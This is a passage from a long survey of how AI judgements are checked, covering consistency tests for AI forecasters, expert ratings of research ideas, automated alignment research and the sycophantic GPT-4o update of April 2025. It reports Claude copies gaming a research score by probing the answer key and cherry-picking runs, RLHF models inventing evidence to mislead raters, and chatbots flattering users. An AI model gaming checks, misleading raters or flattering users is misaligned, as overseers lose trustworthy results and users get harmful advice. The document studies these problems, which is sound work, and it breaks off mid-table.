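Even on ForecastBench, a new system appears in the main table only after 50 days. Short delays like this don't prevent training. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 new questions a day, stores the model's answers and updates the model once the events resolve. But a model can't be trained this year on the outcome of a question about 2040, and long-range forecasters of any kind lack the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein require for trusting intuition.

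Later events may never settle some forecasting questions. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but that nobody knows how far this extends to other questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. We can observe the market after a Democratic victory or after a defeat, but not both, so we can't see what difference the victory made.

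The main substitute for an outcome is to check whether a forecaster's probabilities fit together. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election. Someone could sell the forecaster a $1 ticket on each party for 60 cents. The forecaster would pay $1.20 and get back at most $1, whoever won. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used the guaranteed profit from such bets to measure inconsistency. They tested ten rules, including

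P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

OpenAI's o1-mini often failed even simple consistency checks. In more than half of the question pairs asking whether an event would happen and whether it wouldn't, its probabilities were at least as inconsistent as two that add up to 110%.

Forecasters who broke the rule above less often also tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions made from news. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36 respectively, so that check alone is a poor guide to forecasting accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested few forecasters, and stronger models may be better at both consistency and forecasting. They also published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028, which researchers can use to compare models years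 before the answers are known.

But a forecaster can be consistent without knowing anything. Answering 50% to every question satisfies the rule about opposites, though it breaks the one above, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to fit particular rules, they became more consistent on those rules but not reliably more accurate. A model trained to pass consistency checks could therefore learn to pass them without getting better at forecasting. In Chandak and colleagues' experiment, training on real outcomes improved consistency on long-term questions by 44% on the betting measure, although the training didn't reward consistency. If one forecaster gives 90% and another gives 10% for the same event in 2040, consistency checks can't settle which to believe, because both forecasters can be perfectly consistent.

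## Research ideas: expert ratings compared with results

Anyone who proposes a research idea is partly forecasting that it will work. Testing an idea can take months, so funders, universities and AI companies mostly choose between ideas by asking experts for their opinions. Two linked studies from Stanford University tested how well such opinions predict results. Experts rated a set of written ideas, other researchers carried some of them out, and experts then rated the results.

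### Ratings of untested ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from an AI system with ideas from researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Of the 104 researchers who took part, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas; 24 did both. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, for example to reduce bias or improve accuracy, so that they could be tested later without much computing power.

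The AI system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics. Only about 200 per topic were distinct, and the system ranked these by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote every proposal, human or AI, in the same style. In a small test, experts trying to tell the human and AI proposals apart were right half the time, no better than guessing.

The reviewers, who didn't know where an idea came from, wrote 298 reviews. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality were too small to be conclusive. The researchers may not have offered their best ideas. Most of them thought of an idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

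The reviewers also agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and used one group's scores to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other group agreed with that sorting 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of papers submitted to a major AI conference, who can see experimental results, agreed 72% of the time.

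### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas from the first study. Each chose some topics and was given a random idea on one of them without learning its source. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each submitted a short paper and the code. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know the sources, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

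| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

*Scores for the 43 ideas that researchers carried out. "Before" scores come from the first study.*

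The AI's ideas were rated higher than the human ideas on all four measures at first, but lower on all four at the end. Their ratings fell more than those of the human ideas, and this difference in decline is statistically significant on every measure. The final difference between the two groups is not. Counting every review as separate evidence would make it significant on most measures, but the four or five reviews of each project all depend on the same idea and the same person's work. The study therefore shows that the early ratings were too favorable to the AI's ideas, but not whether the human ideas were better.

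The reviewers' comments help explain the change. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that a method would succeed and judged how interesting that would be. One admitted, "This is pretty hard to predict." Almost all reviewers of the completed projects discussed the results, including those of a method for making a model more empathetic, which did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs, which reviewers of the proposals had mostly overlooked.

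Changes during the work explain only a little of the fall. Six of the AI's proposals called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge the outputs, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas doesn't change the conclusions. The reviewers also considered both groups of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas.

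Selection may also have contributed. Each person submitted one idea, whereas the AI's ideas had ranked highest among thousands. Si and colleagues had chosen the ranking model because it predicted well which papers a conference had accepted. If the ranking favoured whatever impresses reviewers, it would have picked ideas that looked better than they were.

### Opinions informed by results

The final scores are still social feedback. Each project had its own benchmarks, so no single measurement could compare all 43, and reviewers had to decide how impressive each result was. The effectiveness score comes closest to an empirical check because it is based on numbers the method produced.

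The novelty scores are harder to interpret. An idea's novelty doesn't depend on whether it works, but the AI's ideas still lost a full point for novelty. Perhaps a finished paper made it easier to recognise a familiar method, or perhaps disappointing results lowered every score. In either case, the first novelty ratings, which were the main finding of the 2024 study, partly measured something other than novelty.

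A change of reviewers can't by itself explain why the AI ideas' scores fell, because the human ideas went through the same change and three of their four average scores barely moved. But those steady averages don't show that the experts could tell which human ideas would succeed, since in most cases an idea's score before the work correlated only weakly with its score afterwards. For excitement about the AI's ideas, the correlation was moderately negative.

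### Newer models, judged by a score

The AI's ideas in both studies came from a 2024 model. The closest comparison between experts and 2026 models is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which uses a program's scores instead of reviewers' ratings. In it, 24 experts and 20 AI models proposed experiments on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data. A separate AI, Claude Opus 4.8, did all the programming so that skilled programmers wouldn't have an advantage. After each experiment, the program scored the result and the expert or model proposed the next one, with up to 40 hours on one processor.

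The researchers compared how much processor time the experts and the models needed to reach the same score. If the best expert took 40 hours and a model took 20, the model's multiplier was 40/20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) against the best expert on each task, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

The winning ideas weren't especially original. An AI model checked 540 of the models' final submissions against the literature and found no new major components in any of them. The experts' submissions had none either. AI can therefore outperform experts at this kind of research without the novelty that reviewers saw in 2024.

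Part of the advantage may depend on getting a reliable score so quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure the drop wasn't due to chance, and the experts the model was compared with had seen their scores.

### Nine copies of Claude and one number

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that relied even more heavily on such a score. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a problem the company had chosen partly because a program could measure progress on it. The problem is to train a capable model using labels from a weaker one that makes more mistakes. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

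In the main test, the models had to say which of two chat replies was better. The weak "teacher" had half a billion parameters and the strong "student" had four billion. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 15/20 = 0.75, and one that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

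Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The nine copies of Claude then proposed their own methods, trained models and shared their findings on a forum. They could submit predictions to a server for scoring as often as they liked. After five more days, or a combined 800 hours of work, they reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison was uneven because the people tuned existing methods and had much less working time. People also gave each copy a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the copies settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times the human result.

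The work also showed the weakness of judging ideas by how they sound. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the experiment, that Claude succeeded in many directions they had expected to fail. In earlier trials, many ideas that sounded principled did not work. Training a model took less than two hours, so a bad idea could fail the same day, whereas each idea in the Stanford study took a researcher weeks.

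### Where the score stopped being a guide

The PGR of 0.97 was measured on one pair of models and one kind of task. To test whether the methods worked elsewhere, the researchers applied two of the best to new datasets, where models judged whether answers to mathematics and programming problems were correct. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still about twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on programming. It relied on the student's judgement before training, which was much poorer for code.

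The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system. Anthropic calls it the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78 in the original test. It improved results by half a point, within the noise. The method uses the strong model's own preferences to estimate which of the teacher's labels are wrong, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to help. The researchers tried only one way of measuring them, so a better version might still work.

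The score was objective in that Claude couldn't raise it by arguing. But the answer key consisted of preferences between chat replies, and a high score could come from either a generally useful method or quirks of the data or models.

Claude also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. It could work out the correct answer to a question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score went up. It also trained models from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. On the programming dataset, it ran the code to see whether it worked, which bypassed both teacher and student. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

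Limiting submissions prevented the tricks only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Some of the tricks also worked on harder test questions. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing every method on new datasets, which would check the original score.

In a later experiment, Anthropic used withheld tests to check Claude's attempts to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. Anthropic reports that the best fixes worked on benchmarks Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six safety researchers. But Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, and the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results.

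This time Claude also succeeded with a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, while the released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. Sonnet 5 developed its fix on the production model itself, so the fix didn't have to transfer from a small one. The benchmarks are still a proxy for behaviour in real use, and nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

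### Predicting experiments that nobody has run

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts pairs of ideas from published papers and asked which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. The majority vote of five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, with access to older papers, was right on 29 (64.4%).

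That system was 77% accurate on all 1,585 test pairs, while ordinary models of the time did no better than chance. Its accuracy seems to have come from training on past results. It also scored 63.6% on unpublished projects from the Stanford follow-up, so it wasn't relying only on memorized published answers.

The evidence from other sciences is mixed. The Decoder reports a study in which language models predicted the results of neuroscience experiments with 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used harder questions about 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, with some questions asking for a number or an explanation. Models from 2025 and earlier got between 14% and 26% right, and experts got about 20%.

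The experts' one clear advantage was knowing when they could make a good prediction. They were right about 5% of the time on the experiments they considered least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, however predictable they rated an experiment. A laboratory could therefore have skipped some experiments by relying on an expert's prediction, but it had no way to tell which of the models' predictions to trust.

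Newer models predict the results of machine-learning experiments fairly well. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for tasks such as identifying dog breeds, then ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted 82% of the time whether a change would help or harm the result. This figure may overstate the model's usefulness, because half the proposals were meant to make the result worse, while researchers normally choose between ideas that are all meant to help.

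Opus 5.5 was less accurate at predicting the size of an effect. Its predictions explained about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49), and it typically predicted large changes to be only about 60% of their actual size. Accuracy varied widely by task, with an R² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but 0.39 for dog breeds. Under a simple statistical model, choosing its top-ranked idea would achieve 70% (√0.49) of the gain from choosing the best one.

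Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because the same experiment can give different results when repeated. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated this noise by running 24 experiments nine times each. On 1,173 experiments, the best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of using the last score as the prediction and the highest accuracy the noise allows.

Seeing the start of an experiment helps with some predictions but not others. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed forecasters the first fifth of each of 682 real training runs. The strongest language models predicted the rest about as well as the best curve-fitting program when progress was smooth, and better when it was erratic. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail, which is what someone deciding whether to stop a run early most needs to know.

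Imperfect predictions can still save time if someone then runs the chosen experiments. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), an AI research agent used predictions to decide which of its candidate solutions to test. It took about 15 hours to match what it had achieved in 24 hours without the predictions.

An AI model's ranking of its own ideas may add little. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models read recent papers, propose experiments and rank them. Each model's top-ranked experiment matched the one AI auditors later rated most valuable more often than a random pick would, but there was no clear evidence that it did better than the experiment the model had written down first.

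The models also had to set success criteria in advance, and these criteria affected the verdict. Four proposals tested the same hypothesis, and reviewers interpreted the evidence from each as supporting it. The three that required a difference of 5 percentage points passed, but the fourth required 8 and failed.

Kanke could check the rankings because a separate AI system attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last. Nobody attempted the rejected proposals in the Chan–Lam project.

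## Answers rewarded for human approval: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Researchers can test an idea by running an experiment, but much of what people ask a chatbot can't be tested that way. Someone who asks whether to apologise to a sister after a quarrel can only say whether the answer seems good. AI companies collect many such reactions and train their models to get favourable ones. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' reactions to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people.

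### From a new reward to a rollback

OpenAI had updated GPT-4o's personality several times since launching it in May 2024. Each time, it trained the model further, with separate rewards for being correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. These included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

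Before the launch, automated tests of mathematics, programming and general behaviour mostly looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who talked to the model were concerned about its tone, and some said it felt slightly off. But nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and no test measured it. OpenAI launched the update despite the staff's concerns because the users' reactions were positive.

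OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one wrote that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

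Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy: agreeing with users or praising them more than the facts or good judgement justify. OpenAI initially said that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse. Neither of its two accounts of the incident reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so how much that reward contributed is uncertain. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said that the standing instructions at launch had also had unintended effects. Changing them on Sunday removed much of the problem, but that doesn't prove they caused it, because new instructions can also restrain a badly trained model.

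### Why the tests favoured a launch

The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model, which was almost the same thing that the new reward had trained the model to increase. An answer that pleased people without being right would do well on both, so the A/B test couldn't independently check the reward. Many of the automated tests had reliable answer keys, but they covered questions where flattery hardly matters, such as mathematics problems. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked for harm that a malicious user might do, so they were unlikely to catch flattery of an ordinary user asking for advice about a quarrel.

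Only the staff applied a different standard. They knew OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy, and they could notice a fault that nobody had listed. Still, their warning is easy to overrate in hindsight. If some testers feel uneasy before most launches, including the successful ones, their unease is weak evidence that a particular launch will go badly. OpenAI hasn't published how often testers feel uneasy before a launch.

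In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose between several personalities. In its second account, it promised to test for sycophancy before launches, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. Its most important promise was to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was staff's impressions.

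### How a slight preference becomes a habit

In the preference model from the first section, the fitted scores measure approval, and the difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first. Suppose A is a confident wrong answer, B is a correct answer with a few caveats, and raters prefer A 60% of the time. The fitted difference in scores is then

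r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

This reward model is accurate, since it predicts exactly what the raters do. The trouble comes when training pursues the higher score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal case, in which training finds the best possible balance between a high score and staying close to the original model. If β is the strength of the training, then

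odds of A after training = odds of A before × e^(β(r_A − r_B))

In the example, each unit of β multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

| Wrong answers before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 86% |

*Share of wrong answers after training, when raters prefer them 60% of the time.*

With mild training, a model that starts out giving the right and wrong answers equally often ends up giving each as often as raters prefer it. With strong training, it gives the wrong answer almost every time, even though four raters in ten preferred the right one. Some systems skip this training and instead write several answers and return the one with the highest score. For these systems, the size of the raters' preference doesn't matter. If 10% of answers are wrong and the system writes 16, at least one is wrong 81% of the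 time. In those cases the system returns a wrong answer, whether raters prefer such answers 51% or 99% of the time.

However, the fitted scores don't always favour the answer that wins most comparisons. Suppose the wrong answer beats nine different correct answers 60% of the time but loses to a tenth, exceptionally clear one 99% of the time. It wins about 54% of all the comparisons, but its score is slightly lower than the correct answers' average because the one lopsided defeat outweighs the nine narrow wins. Some correct answers that nearly everyone recognises as better can therefore protect a model from a mild bias.

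Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They used publicly available reward models to score 64 answers to each question that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Optimising for approval therefore made answers more accurate on most of the questions.

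Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy: a penalty subtracted from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. In the simple example above, the penalty is 0.41, the amount by which raters had overvalued the wrong answer. But applying it requires a way to detect when a user is wrong and when an answer agrees with them, and training would push the model towards any mistakes in that detection.

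### Raters against the clock

These calculations take the raters' bias as given. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could check a model's answers before and after it was trained for approval. The models had only seven billion parameters and are now several generations old, but the experiment is still useful because each task had an answer key that the raters couldn't see.

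In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. Wen and colleagues trained the model twice for this task, once with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could run it and write their own tests. The raters didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and they earned more when they were right.

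| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Answers that raters approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

*Change from before training to after it. The last row covers only problems that both versions got wrong.*

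Anyone who looked only at approval would have concluded that the model had improved. In the first reading test, the raters ended up being wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes for both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on the newer programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The raters were worse at judging because the trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. The original reading model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which was easy to notice. After training, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic journals with made-up quotations full of statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. The programs became harder to read, so the students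 relied more on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote but failed many of the tests in the full set.

The programming result needs careful interpretation because the reward came from automatic tests rather than people. Wen and colleagues had noticed that raters usually tried two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the set. This imitates a hurried person fairly well, but it is also a weak automatic checker like those in the section on faulty checkers. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the models got more answers right and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often, so the damage came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

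### How much people prefer agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta used three large collections of human preferences to test the idea that people simply like being agreed with and that chatbots learn this from them. They had an AI model rate how strongly each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Its ratings matched human judges' about 92% of the time.

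| Collection | Who chose between replies | Chose the more agreeable reply | Chose the less agreeable reply | Difference on mistaken moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

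*In the remaining comparisons the two replies were equally agreeable.*

Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider the overall preference weak, and found it was often strongest where agreement was right, as when a user stated a true fact. Both findings count against the simple explanation. But a weak preference can still matter. Excluding ties, people in the first two collections chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the example above. A model trained on those choices might learn to agree when the user is right, or might learn the simpler rule of agreeing in general.

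The last column suggests that much depends on who is rating. Visitors to Chatbot Arena mostly judge answers to their own questions, and they strongly favoured replies that supported their mistaken claims. Shapira and colleagues had predicted something similar, since people who hold a false belief tend to see a reply that agrees with it as correct. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also come from users judging answers to their own questions. The three collections also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

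Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect after training. The 14 models they tested agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often when a short profile of the user came just before the question. The users were fictional, and the models answered only one message each. Still, the result is relevant to the April update, which also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of users. OpenAI had said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a general effect.

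### What agreement does to the user

Sycophancy didn't end with the rollback. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models were also tested on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. The community had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. The community's verdict is an opinion based on one person's account, so this figure measures how often the models disagreed with other people, not how often they were wrong.

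Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Half got one that readily took their side, about as often as commercial models do. This group ended up more convinced than the rest that they had been right (by about one point on a seven-point scale) and less willing to apologise or make amends (by half a point). They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. They rated its answers 9% higher, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. A company choosing between the two chatbots by these ratings would have kept the one that made people less willing to repair a relationship.

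In two related experiments, people read a reply to an imagined dispute. Neither the reply's tone (warm or neutral) nor its stated source (an AI or a person) made a clear difference to how much it swayed them. Making a chatbot sound less friendly or labelling its answers is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

People may notice some of what they lose when a chatbot agrees with them. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. Those whose chatbot agreed with them enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to return to it. Those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. A popular chatbot with its ordinary settings had much the same effects as the agreeable one. Asking users "Did this make you think?" might therefore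 reward a different chatbot from asking "Did you like this?", although people can feel they have learned something when what they learned is false.

Methods that reduce sycophancy may also make a model slower to accept justified corrections. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats sycophancy as an excess of a useful ability, that of revising an answer in response to new information. Even a user's bare assertion is weak evidence, and a user who has just read a thermometer knows the temperature better than the model does.

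### When the answer changes the rater's mind

How far an AI's answer can sway the person rating it depends on how persuasive AI is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their view of a British policy before and after a text conversation with an AI or a person trying to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, done paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had only chatted about something neutral. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

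The AI's advantage came mainly from quantity. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the 13 groups in the main comparison, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. These are correlations between group averages, but the experiment that limited the AI's messages reduced both the number of claims and the amount of persuasion.

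The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Training an AI on ratings given straight after such conversations would therefore do little to reward it for checking its claims, and would reward it for making more of them.

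Unlike an ordinary assistant, the AI systems in this study had instructions to persuade, and people were discussing policies rather than grading answers. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. But training on ratings uses the opinion a person holds when rating, so the later fading wouldn't correct the reward.

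### Where ratings work, and how to improve them

For some qualities, as with the bakery owner's joke, people's approval is what a developer wants to measure. Liu and colleagues point out that tone, politeness and creativity are hard to teach from example answers because no single answer is correct, but people can easily say which of two answers they prefer. Even here, the rating should match the goal. A thumbs-up on the first day can't show whether praise that is pleasant then will become tiresome after a month.

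For factual questions, the simplest improvement is to give people more time. The answer key in Wen and colleagues' reading task also came from people. Three to five of them read each passage without a time limit and voted on the answer, and they hadn't read an AI's argument for the wrong one. The raters, who had three minutes, did the same kind of work under worse conditions. The study didn't test which of these differences mattered most, but it is a good reason to check many quick judgements against a few careful, independent ones.

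Tools help raters less if the model has learned to get past them. The students could check every program empirically by running it, but they tried only a few simple inputs, and the model's training had favoured programs that passed simple tests. They needed harder tests than the ones the training reward had imitated. Experts are more likely to think of such tests, as METR's software maintainers did when they found bugs in patches that had passed the official tests. AI models can also help raters find mistakes, or replace the raters altogether, but they make errors of their own.

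Another approach is to ask for the rating later, when the person knows what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advised shoppers. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, but the shopper could see only what the chatbot wrote. One shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. After ordinary training for approval, the chatbot claimed that two did. The shopper would rate that conversation highly but later regret the purchase.

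Liang and colleagues scored the real value of the advice to shoppers. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scores 0.8. As training for immediate approval went on, shoppers' ratings rose but the real value fell below zero, so they would have done better, on average, to buy nothing.

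In the alternative method, the rater saw what the shopper had bought and whether it met the requirement before giving a rating. Ratings and real value then rose together, and the chatbot told the shopper that no television had 8K. Another AI model simulated most of the shoppers and raters, but Liang and colleagues also ran a study with people, who made better purchases and were more satisfied when they used the chatbot trained this way.

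The outcomes shown to the raters were simulated as well, but they don't have to be perfectly accurate for the method to help. In ordinary training, a rater has to guess how a purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can improve its rating by making the rater too optimistic. If the predicted outcome comes from a source that the chatbot's words can't influence, exaggerating doesn't improve the rating. Training with an inaccurate simulator would still teach the chatbot some wrong things, but it wouldn't reward the chatbot for deceiving the shopper.

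This works well for televisions because a table lists their features, and a shopper soon finds out what the screen can do. The consequences of personal advice are harder to see. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction should help when bad advice eventually becomes obvious to the person who took it. But someone whose chatbot agreed that a quarrel was their sister's fault may never apologise or hear her side, and may remain satisfied with the advice for years.

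## AI as the judge of work with no answer key

People may never find out that the advice they took was bad, so an AI company can't always rely on their later feedback. Experts can judge the advice, but a single training run may produce a hundred thousand answers, far more than a few experts can read. Many developers therefore use AI models as judges. With short stories or moral arguments, there is nothing to run or measure, so the model's rating is only another opinion.

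### A scarce expert and a cheaper judge

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how far a small amount of expert judgement can stretch. They used three models: a writer, an expert whose time they treated as scarce, and a cheap judge that learned to imitate the expert. In one setting, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment project, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The cheap judge started as a copy of the writer. In the most successful version, training went as follows:

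1. The writer produces some answers. The expert writes a critique of each one and gives it a score from 0 to 100.
2. The cheap judge trains on these critiques and scores until it can write similar ones.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the writer to score well with the cheap judge.
4. After a few hundred steps, the expert grades a fresh batch of the writer's answers, the judge trains on those too, and step 3 resumes.

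The fourth step keeps the judge up to date as training changes the writer's answers.

For comparison, Ye and Benton trained writers with the expert grading every answer. This raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They treated these gains as the most that training could achieve and measured how much of each gain the cheaper methods recovered.

| Who graded during training | Stories | Research plans |
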